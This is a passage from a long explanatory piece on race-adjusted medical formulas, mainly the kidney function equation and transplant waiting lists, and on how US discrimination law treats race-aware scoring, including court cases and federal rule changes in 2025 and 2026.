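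The designers of race-adjusted formulas often meant to help. David Jones, a psychiatrist and Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, told The Markup that people saw many of these tools as a progressive way to serve Black patients well, but did not look carefully enough at how the tools worked in practice.

### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly takes time, so laboratories usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* reports that earlier studies found more creatinine, on average, in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The standard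 equations therefore raised the estimate for Black patients. Many laboratory reports listed two results, as the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY describes, and the one for Black patients could overestimate kidney function by as much as 16%.

The higher figure could delay a transplant. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit organisation, runs the US organ waiting list under a federal contract. Its software ranks kidney candidates mainly by waiting time. For an adult, this time starts when they register with a GFR of 20 millilitres per minute or less, or when they start regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Each day adds 1/365 of a point to the candidate's score.

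The federal court opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* describes how this affected one patient. In September 2011, a blood test gave Dexter Welch, who is Black, an estimate of 19 without the race term. Multiplying by the race term of 1.21 raised it to 23, above the cut-off. His waiting time originally ran from April 2018, when he started dialysis. In late 2023, his hospital found the 2011 result and UNOS credited him with the 2,417 days in between, worth 6.62 points. But the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 because of his poor health, so he could no longer receive a kidney.

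Multiplying a Black patient's estimated GFR by 1.21 and keeping the cut-off at 20 has the same effect as leaving the estimate alone and lowering the cut-off to 16.5. If a patient's GFR falls by 3 a year, dropping from 20 to 16.5 takes about 14 months. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that their estimates fell below 20 significantly sooner when calculated without the race term.

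Whether the race term broke the same-standard norm depends on its accuracy. If Welch's true GFR in 2011 was 23, the rule treated him like a white patient with the same kidney function. If his true GFR was 19, he had to become sicker than a white patient to qualify.

### Lungs and the choice of a norm

Lung tests use race to set the expected result. In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that measures how much air the lungs can move. The doctor then compares the result with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would achieve:

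percentage of expected = measured capacity / expected capacity × 100

The adjustment lowers the expected lung capacity for Black patients. Suppose it is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.6 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and a clinic orders more tests for anyone below 80% of their expected capacity. If both men manage 3.0 litres, the white man is at 75% and gets more tests, while the Black man is at 83% and does not. The Markup reports that this adjustment makes it harder for Black patients to get onto the transplant waiting list.

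A norm of this kind can make the effects of past harm look normal. Suppose Black and white men would both have an average lung capacity of 4.0 litres in clean air, but half of the Black men in the reference sample grew up with polluted air that reduced their capacity to 3.2 litres. The average for Black men in the sample is then 3.6 litres. A doctor who uses this figure will put the men with damaged lungs at 89% of expected instead of 80%, and will see nothing wrong with a Black man from a clean neighbourhood who has lost 0.4 litres to disease. The error here is in the standard of comparison, unlike label bias, which makes the recorded outcome misleading.

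A defender of the adjustment can reply that if the difference does not come from damage, a shared norm will label some healthy Black people as ill. A surgeon might then wrongly judge one of them unfit for an operation. Spirometry cannot settle this disagreement, because it measures lung capacity but not its causes.

In an evaluation, the City of New York credits a coalition of local hospitals with persuading the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, to update its recommendations on dropping race-based norms. Changing practice takes longer, and five of the eight coalition institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

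### Was the kidney adjustment accurate?

Critics of the race term object to the category itself. The equations classified patients only as Black or not Black, so two patients with the same blood test, age and sex could get different estimates because one was recorded as Black and the other was not. UNOS later acknowledged, in a statement quoted in the Welch opinion, that the two categories did not account for people of mixed race and ignored genetic diversity among Black people. KFF's earlier brief, *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, states that genetic ancestry correlates poorly with commonly used racial categories.

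The evidence for the adjustment was also weak at first. WHYY traces the adjustment to a 1999 equation that relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. Courts in the waiting-list cases have called the usual explanation, that Black people have more muscle, debunked science. The complaint about small samples applies less to a 2009 equation, which was developed on 8,254 people and tested on another 3,896, according to *Kidney function estimation equations*. Those totals may still include few Black participants.

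But a difference in averages can exist even if the usual explanation for it is wrong. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that people with African ancestry do have higher creatinine on average, and that deleting race from the older equations without changing anything else makes them underestimate GFR more among Black adults. The main argument for keeping the race term was that removing a predictive input can make estimates worse for the group the change was supposed to help.

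The alternative to simply deleting the race term is to refit the equation, which means recalculating all its other numbers without race. Suppose that at a given creatinine level, true GFR averages 23 in Black patients and 20 in everyone else, and that three in ten patients are Black.

| Equation | Estimate for Black patients | Estimate for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| With an accurate race term | 23 (correct) | 20 (correct) |
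| Race term deleted | 20 (3 too low) | 20 (correct) |
| Refitted without race | 20.9 (2.1 too low) | 20.9 (0.9 too high) |

Refitting spreads the error across both groups, while deletion leaves all of it with Black patients. In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. After ten months of work, it recommended a refitted equation for all US laboratories, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the new equation is

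estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 therefore has an estimate of 19.7, whatever his race.

The new equation's errors follow the pattern in the table. According to *CYSTATIN C*, it tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it slightly in others, and the 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black. *CYSTATIN C* also reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without a separate value for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. This approach deletes the race term without refitting the equation, so it keeps the better estimates for the majority and all the error from removing race falls on Black patients.

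Experts disagreed sharply about the change. Some saw it as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice, while others thought it was unscientific to treat race as a yes-or-no fact, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

The usual measure of accuracy was too loose to show whether an equation placed patients near a cut-off correctly. The study behind the new equation counted how many people had an estimate within 30% of their measured GFR. By that standard, any estimate from 14 to 26 is accurate for someone with a true GFR of 20. The race term changed estimates by 16% to 21%, so an equation could do well on this measure and still put a patient like Welch on the wrong side of the cut-off. Zelnick and colleagues also found that commonly used estimates did not correspond well with directly measured kidney function in the Black adults they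 studied. Including race may have improved estimates on average, but it did not make them reliable for individual patients.

### Giving back lost waiting time

UNOS banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function from its waiting list in July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost. In January 2023, a new policy required hospitals to look for Black candidates whose earlier estimates were above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it, and to backdate their waiting time.

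This policy is itself race-specific, and in one respect it does more than remove the race term. Under the normal rules, a low GFR counts toward waiting time only once a patient has registered. A white patient with Welch's history would have had an estimate of 19 in 2011, but if he registered in 2019, as Welch did, his waiting time would have started when he began dialysis in 2018. The correction credits Welch from 2011, which makes sense if the race term was the reason nobody registered him earlier. That must be true of some patients and not others, and nobody can tell which from old blood tests.

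The main evidence on the correction's effects is a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* summarises. The researchers used records from January 2022 to June 2025 to compare transplant rates before and after the correction, by race and dialysis status. The analysis covered more than 181,000 adults, according to Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). More than 21,000 candidates received extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings.

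This was not a randomized trial, so other changes during those years may have contributed to the increase. But the policy is a straightforward explanation, since candidates move up the list mainly by accumulating waiting time. The increase also appeared in both Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and those who joined afterwards.

*Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates*, a post on the blog of the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, reports that the policy did not reduce access for other racial or ethnic groups. This is surprising, because a kidney that goes to one person cannot go to another. The loss to others may have been too small to detect. Black candidates make up roughly 30% of the list, according to Word In Black (2026), so if the number of kidneys had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for them would have meant a loss of about 2.3 per 1,000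 for everyone else. A growing supply of kidneys could also have hidden the loss.

*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports a finding by Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the year after the policy began. Those listings had a significantly higher rate of transplants from deceased donors. The share of listings that received extra time varied between hospitals. A hospital can give credit only if it finds an old test result, and Schold points out that patients with better access to health care probably had more of them. WHYY describes staff searching through years-old records after hours and at weekends. The correction may therefore have helped Black patients who rarely saw a doctor least, including some whom the race term had harmed.

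Twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area dropped race from four clinical tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the systems changed the kidney equation. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of those patients received a kidney during 2023. These figures have no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 63 would have had a transplant anyway.

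### The same equation in the wider population

Most people who have a kidney test are not waiting for a transplant, and the new equation's effects on them are more mixed. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that, among 246.6 million people in the United States, the estimated number with chronic kidney disease fell from 29.6 million under the 2009 equation to 26.9 million under the new one. A study of 1.6 million Swedish adults found a similar decrease.

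The total fell by 2.7 million because the new equation tends to give higher estimates to people who are not Black, and they are most of the population. Black patients became more likely to receive a diagnosis. Some people who lost a diagnosis will have avoided needless worry and treatment, while others may have a disease that their doctors will now find later. The figures are counts of diagnoses, not of changes in health, so they do not show which effect is larger.

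The new equation can also work against Black patients. A lower estimate helps someone who needs a kidney but counts against someone who offers one, because hospitals want donors with healthy kidneys. *Eliminating Race From eGFR Calculations* (Bellini, Nozdrin and colleagues, 2022) calls for a reappraisal of the change because it could affect transplants from living donors, which the paper describes as the best treatment for kidney failure. If Black patients' relatives are often Black too, the equation could put a patient on the transplant list sooner but rule out a sister willing to donate.

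Kidney estimates also guide the choice and dose of some drugs. An overestimate can lead to an overdose, and an underestimate can lead a doctor to give too little of a drug or withhold it. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly.

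### Where a higher score brings treatment

Race terms can also make Black patients look less healthy. The standard US equation for heart disease, from 2013, estimates patients' ten-year risk from their cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and classification as Black or white (Pharmacy Times, 2026). It gives Black patients a higher risk than otherwise equivalent patients. Doctors use the result to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. KFF warns in its earlier brief that the race term may therefore lead to disproportionate prescribing to Black patients, and says that the term is now optional in the calculator in national use.

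Whether this helps or harms Black patients depends on whether the higher estimate is right. If it is, removing race would leave some of them without a drug that could prevent a heart attack. The diabetes study raised the same concern about screening for Asian patients.

| Decision | Effect of the race term on Black patients' results | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the kidney transplant list | Kidneys look healthier | They qualify sooner |
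| Donating a kidney | Kidneys look healthier | Hospitals turn down more willing donors |
| Joining the lung transplant list | Lungs look healthier | They qualify sooner |
| Prescribing statins | Heart risk looks higher | Doctors offer fewer of them the drug |

A rule that always removes race from the formulas will therefore help Black patients in some decisions and not in others. Accuracy matters in all of these decisions. On the transplant lists, where patients compete for organs, an error that favours one group also leaves fewer organs for another.

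An opinion article, Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), argues that the science became more accurate after race was removed. Removing an input cannot by itself improve the best possible prediction, as the comparison of separate and shared models showed. A new formula can still be more accurate than an old one if its designers also use newer records or better measurements, or if the old formula's race term was fitted to too few people. In the kidney case, removing race made the estimates slightly less accurate for people who are not Black, and the clearest gain in accuracy came from adding another blood test.

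### Measuring instead of guessing

That test measures cystatin C, a protein whose level in the blood also reflects how well the kidneys filter. Estimates that use it do not depend on race or ancestry, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, but the test is relatively expensive and not widely available. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that race-free equations combining cystatin C with creatinine are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and other patients. A clinic that uses both tests can avoid a racial adjustment without accepting a known error.

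A hospital that cannot afford the second test for every patient could reserve it for those close to an important cut-off. The kidney waiting list already accepts a directly measured GFR as well as an estimate. A direct measurement in 2011 could have shown whether Welch's true figure was nearer to 19 or 23, and it would have cost little compared with years of dialysis.

However, replacing race with another fact about the body does not guarantee a better estimate. An older kidney formula, Cockcroft-Gault, uses creatinine, age, sex and body weight but not race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* describes it as imprecise in obese patients. The formula also predates standardised creatinine tests.

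Other race-adjusted tools have no such substitute. A heart-risk score predicts a future event, so no test can measure the outcome directly. Diabetes can be measured directly with a screening test, but the score is used to decide who should have that test. A doctor can measure a patient's lung capacity but, without an earlier test, cannot measure what it would have been if the patient had always been healthy. The case for keeping race is therefore stronger for the heart and diabetes scores than for the kidney equation, if the evidence for the adjustment is good.

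Taking race out of a formula may also change little if doctors still consider race themselves. A calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean has had a race-free version since 2021. New York hospitals in the coalition found that their staff hardly used the calculator. Race still often influenced how staff counselled these patients, according to the Digital Medicine Society, so the coalition shifted its focus to counselling.

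### The lawsuits over waiting time

At least ten people have sued UNOS over the kidney formula since 2023, according to Word In Black. Anthony Randall, a Black patient in Los Angeles, was one of the earliest. In December 2022, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center called him in for a transplant. He waited 17 hours, then learned that he was the reserve and that the kidney had gone to someone else. He argues that he would have received a kidney by then if his waiting time had not reflected the race term. He sued UNOS and the hospital in April 2023, seeking to represent Black patients across the country, and later received a transplant.

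UNOS's main defence is that hospitals chose the formula. It told the court in *Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024) that it had neither developed nor encouraged race-adjusted estimates, and that not forbidding a practice is different from promoting it. When it later sought to leave a proposed class action, it called its policy "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Randall replies that UNOS allowed the race term for years and knowingly used the inflated scores to rank patients.

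In March 2024, the federal court in Los Angeles let Randall's main discrimination claims against UNOS go ahead. One relies on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance, and another on a California civil rights law. The court found it plausible that UNOS had encouraged the use of the race term, partly because UNOS later had to change its policy to prohibit it. But at that stage a court has to accept plausible allegations as true. The court also dismissed Randall's request for an order to stop the practice, because he had already received a kidney.

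Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which Welch sued along with UNOS, argued that it had applied an accepted medical standard in good faith and in line with UNOS policy. Both defendants also argued that Welch had waited too long to sue, because he could have learned about the race term years earlier. The Tennessee court rejected the claim that he was too late, reasoning that patients have no reason to look for racial discrimination by their own doctors.

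Welch still lost his Title VI claim against UNOS in February 2025. The court held that Title VI does not apply to UNOS because its government contract is payment for services, not financial assistance, according to Midpage's summary of *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025). It allowed discrimination claims against Vanderbilt to continue because the two sides still disputed important facts, including whether the hospital had intended to discriminate. The defendants also argued that many factors determine who is offered a kidney. This could be a serious obstacle for patients, because records can show how many days of waiting time a patient lost, but it is harder to show which kidney the patient would have been offered with those days counted.

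Other courts have let similar claims proceed. In September 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss a case brought by two more patients, Deon Santos and Mark Thompson. In February 2026, a judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS to proceed, according to *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026). The Georgia ruling does not necessarily conflict with the Tennessee ruling, because Welch's Title VI claim also survived UNOS's motion to dismiss and failed only when the court examined the evidence about the contract.

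The Los Angeles case could affect the most people. In February 2026, the judge was considering whether Randall's suit could proceed as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). The suit alleges that the race term delayed transplants for thousands of Black patients.

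## What the law allows

US law distinguishes between claims that a rule uses race (disparate treatment) and claims that a race-neutral rule disadvantages a racial group (disparate impact). A designer who avoids one claim can face the other. The patients who sued over the kidney formula could point to a rule that used their race. If the formula had ignored race and Black patients had still waited longer, they would have needed a disparate impact claim, which private individuals cannot bring under Title VI.

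### Two doctrines that pull in opposite directions

Separate cut-offs are clearly open to a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait. Separate scoring is too, unless courts accept Hellman's argument that race only determines which other facts count.

Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. According to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, the Supreme Court recognised such claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not link them to job performance.

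Suppose an employer used the fictional lender's scores to hire 50% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact, and B's rate is two-fifths of A's. The employer would have to show that its standard is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it succeeded, applicants could win by identifying an equally useful method that produces a smaller gap and that the employer refuses to adopt. A model that predicts more accurately for group B might be such a method.

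Neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact doctrine includes the equal opportunity criterion. The first step of a disparate impact case is usually to compare selection rates, as demographic parity does. The employer can then defend itself by appealing to something like the norm that everyone should be judged by the same standard.

The employer could close the gap by lowering B's cut-off, but that would be disparate treatment of applicants in A. New Haven, Connecticut, faced a similar problem in 2003, when a promotion exam for firefighters left no Black candidate eligible for immediate promotion. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate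 impact if it didn't.

The Court did not decide whether the city had also violated the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" was coming. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that conflict is now ready to be resolved.

### When strict scrutiny applies

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts government bodies, such as a criminal court or a public hospital. It doesn't apply to a private lender, which is governed by statutes instead. Title VI extends the constitutional standard to private organizations that receive federal money.

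Judges apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, even if it means to help a disadvantaged group. They also apply it to a neutral rule that a government adopted for a racially discriminatory purpose. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not prove such a purpose. It found no constitutional violation even though Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants.

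Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its use of race serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. In a rule on Title VI, the Department of Justice (2025) cites a recent Supreme Court opinion that requires the least restrictive means.

Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023) shows how hard this test is to pass. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that courts could not measure aims such as training future leaders, that the racial categories were crude, that some applicants lost places because of their race, and that the programmes had no end point. The majority listed only two interests outside higher education that the Court had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such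 as a race riot. A university may still credit an applicant for courage or determination in the face of discrimination.

A county would therefore struggle to show that it needs race in its pretrial risk score, since adding race did not improve predictions in the Broward County data. A public clinic using the race-aware diabetes score would have a better argument, because the score prevents some missed diagnoses. But the clinic would have to explain why a race-neutral measure could not do the same, and why a category as broad as "Asian" is precise enough. Equalizing true positive rates would be even harder to defend as a remedy for general disadvantage, because the Court does not accept remedying the effects of societal discrimination as a compelling interest.

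### A job test scored within racial groups

The closest US precedent for separate cut-offs is the General Aptitude Test Battery, which public employment offices once gave to job seekers. The US Employment Service, which works with the states to refer people to employers, developed the test in the 1940s and promoted it in the 1980s for referrals to almost every kind of job. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so employers would have seen few of them if offices had referred people in order of raw score.

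The service instead converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else), a practice critics called race-norming. Suppose the average raw score is 100 in the majority and 85 in a minority, with a standard deviation of 15 in each, so that about two-thirds of each group score within 15 points of its average. A raw score of 100 is then at the 50th percentile for the majority but the 84th for the minority. If an office refers everyone at or above the 80th percentile, a majority applicant needs a raw score of about 113 and a minority applicant needs about 98.

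In 1986, the Justice Department objected that the practice discriminated against white applicants, and the government asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's committee reported in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) that the test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction. People with the same score performed about equally well regardless of race, and where the predictions for Black workers were off, they tended to be slightly too high.

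The committee supported adjusting such a test because of its errors, although supporters of a single cut-off would see no reason to do so. An imprecise test screens out many people who would have done the job well, and it screens out a larger share of such people in a group with lower average scores. The committee recommended adjustments that would give able minority applicants about the same chance of referral as able majority applicants. This is close to the equal opportunity criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed for machine learning 27 years later.

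The possible size of the effect can be calculated for a hypothetical test that has a correlation of 0.3 with job performance and two groups whose average scores are one standard deviation apart. A given score is assumed to predict the same performance in both groups. Applicants count as able if they would do the job better than the average majority applicant. The office refers the top fifth of majority applicants.

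| | Majority | Minority, same raw cut-off | Minority, within-group percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicants whom the office refers | 27% | 6% | 29% |
| Referred applicants who are able | 67% | 65% | 55% |

Scoring within groups almost equalises the true positive rates, but it gives employers a weaker set of minority candidates. It also raises an objection of principle, because an able white applicant who tested badly suffered from the same imprecision in the test and got no adjustment.

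Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. When choosing or referring people for jobs or promotions, employers and agencies may not adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. The Act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an employer must avoid an unjustified racial gap but may not close it by rescoring people. The remaining option is to change the test. In Ricci, the Supreme Court relied on the ban, reasoning that if a city may not rescore an exam by race, it certainly may not discard the exam to get a different racial result.

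The ban seems to cover an algorithm that scores applicants' answers to an online assessment. It is less clear whether a score computed from a work history counts as a "test".

### Accurate averages are no defence

Race-norming departed from the most accurate prediction. In City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court had already considered a rule that followed the statistics. Women live longer than men on average, so a monthly pension for a woman costs more. The department made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary, for the same monthly pension.

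The Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, but still held that the department had violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The statute protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. These women took home less pay while they worked and got nothing in return. The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that in insurance, people who turn out to be good risks always subsidise those who turn out to be bad ones.

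The pension fund had done roughly what supporters of race-aware scores recommend. It used sex to estimate each person's expected cost as accurately as it could, and charged everybody by the same standard. The Court also noted that actuaries could find racial differences in life expectancy, but that nobody could reasonably read the statute to allow lower take-home pay because of them. Five years later, in Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris, the Court ruled that an employer's pension plan could not pay women smaller monthly benefits either.

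US credit law reaches a similar result. According to an economist quoted by Yang and Dobbie, the law is commonly read to require mortgage lenders to decide as if they did not know an applicant's race, even if race would be a good proxy for risks they cannot easily observe. The fictional lender could not legally adopt a race-aware score in the United States, however accurate it was. This rule can protect minority borrowers when using race would raise their estimated risk, as in the audit of a large online lender.

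### Using race in design but not in decisions

Designers need data on race to find out whether a model treats racial groups differently, so a ban on all awareness of race would block most attempts at correction. Xiang warns in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that courts could permit biased algorithms while treating corrections to them as illegal. Fear of liability already discourages companies from measuring bias. In 2019, the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used neither protected traits nor close substitutes for them. It dropped this protection from the final rule in 2020.

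Some scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Xiang, defend race-aware corrections under the case law on affirmative action. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that this concedes too much. Affirmative action needs special justification because it treats some people differently by race. She thinks courts should ask whether a correction discriminates at all before asking whether it is justified. Governments collect data on race and employers try to attract more diverse applicants, and neither practice normally counts as discrimination.

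Kim points out that a designer chooses the training records, the outcome to predict and the features, and that different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. No single correct model exists before the designer considers fairness. Kim therefore concludes that a white applicant rejected under the final model cannot claim that an earlier draft entitled him to approval.

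A hospital might notice that predicted costs understate how ill its Black patients are, and switch to predicting illness. A lender might collect more repayment records from group B. Both act on what they know about race, but each still gives the same answer to any two people with the same file. Kim thinks many changes of this kind are lawful without special justification, while some other strategies probably are not. It is less clear whether the law allows using a person's race when making a prediction about them, though she sees strong arguments that some such uses are lawful.

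Ricci gives her view some support. The majority objected to New Haven's decision to discard results after people had taken the exam, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to all races. Her view is weakest when a designer compares two equally accurate models and picks the one that approves more people in group B, because race then determines which model applicants face, even though neither model uses race as an input.

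Yang and Dobbie argue that their two training methods respect equal protection because a person's own race doesn't affect their score. Contrary to the usual legal view, they think common risk tools violate the same principle by letting criminal history and other inputs stand in for race. Xiang looks for a compromise based on causation. US statutes forbid decisions made "because of" race, so a designer who uses racial data to cancel the effect of race on the inputs could claim to be following the law. Courts would then have to decide which differences race caused, and specialists often disagree about that.

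Yang and Dobbie, Xiang, and Kim all published before the Harvard ruling, which some now read as barring these approaches. The Department of Justice reasons that people required to avoid unintended racial gaps will consider race and treat groups differently to do so, which the Equal Protection Clause forbids. It was writing about funding rules, not algorithms. But if aiming at a different racial result is itself suspect, Kim's designer has a legal problem even when the finished model does not use race.

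A pending Supreme Court case may show how far this reasoning extends. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes a lottery for places at four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils qualify for the lottery through standardised test scores, but those at more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the more affluent schools, and a group of parents claims that the county designed the rule to admit fewer Asian American pupils and more Black and Latino pupils. The county says the lottery is colour-blind.

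The rule sets a separate cut-off for each school, much as the fictional lender could favour group B by favouring southern addresses. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still won a larger share of places than their share of applicants. In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether people who say a neutral policy targeted them must show this kind of disproportionate harm. If the parents win, public bodies that adjust race-blind rules to change racial outcomes will face more lawsuits.

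### Federal rules in late 2026

The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn from much of disparate impact law. Disparate treatment remains illegal in every field below.

| Field | Main federal law | Disparate impact in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII | Still in the statute, and workers can sue, but the federal enforcement agency is moving away from it |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The federal regulation denies that the law covers it |
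| Bodies with federal funding, including many hospitals | Title VI | Major agencies have dropped it, and individuals cannot sue over it |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Still recognised |

The change began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order uses the language of the same-standard norm, appealing to a principle that "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and treats people as individuals. It says the threat of liability all but forces businesses to consider race.

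The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Department of Transportation (2026) and the Department of Education (2026) followed. The Department of Health and Human Services, which funds much of American health care, did the same in July 2026. It argued that the old provisions encouraged hospitals and others to balance their results by race. It will still investigate intentional discrimination and consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent.

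LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS issued the rule without the usual public comment period. HHS also deleted a provision that let funded organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they had not served adequately. Hospitals can no longer rely on that provision for race-specific remedies, such as the restored waiting time for kidneys. The Supreme Court had already barred private suits over disparate impact under Title VI in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), so patients harmed by a race-blind formula have no remedy under that law.

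A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibits discriminatory tools for patient care decisions. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* calls this a strong step. A court later struck down part of the rule, but HHS stated in June 2026 that the core protections remained in effect.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote the main credit regulation in April 2026. The old text, from 1977, included an "effects test" for neutral practices. In the new text, the bureau affirms that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, objects that the rule contradicts 50 years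 of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Judges do not have to follow the bureau's reading, and it is unclear whether they will agree with it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

The same rule ended the main legal way to set a lower cut-off for one race. Credit law lets lenders run special purpose programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get loans. Lenders could previously define the eligible group by race, but they can no longer define it by race, colour, national origin or sex. The fictional lender could still run a programme for people with low incomes, for example, which would reach some poor applicants in A and miss richer ones in B.

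Employment law is harder for the executive branch to change, because disparate impact is in the statute. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had interpreted Title VII's disparate impact provisions unconstitutionally. In its view, courts should presume that an employer's selection methods are job-related. Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the federal employment agencies replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced both doctrines without finding a conflict. They also criticised the opinion for relying on Scalia's Ricci concurrence, which no other justice joined.

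The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer that stopped checking its hiring algorithm for racial gaps could still lose a lawsuit from a rejected applicant.

The EEOC, however, now gives priority to disparate treatment in its enforcement plan, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw the guidelines on selection tests, the source of the four-fifths rule. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

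In June 2026, the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The withdrawal does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). But those decisions came before the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores, so an employer cannot safely treat them as permission for separate cut-offs.

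### The European Union

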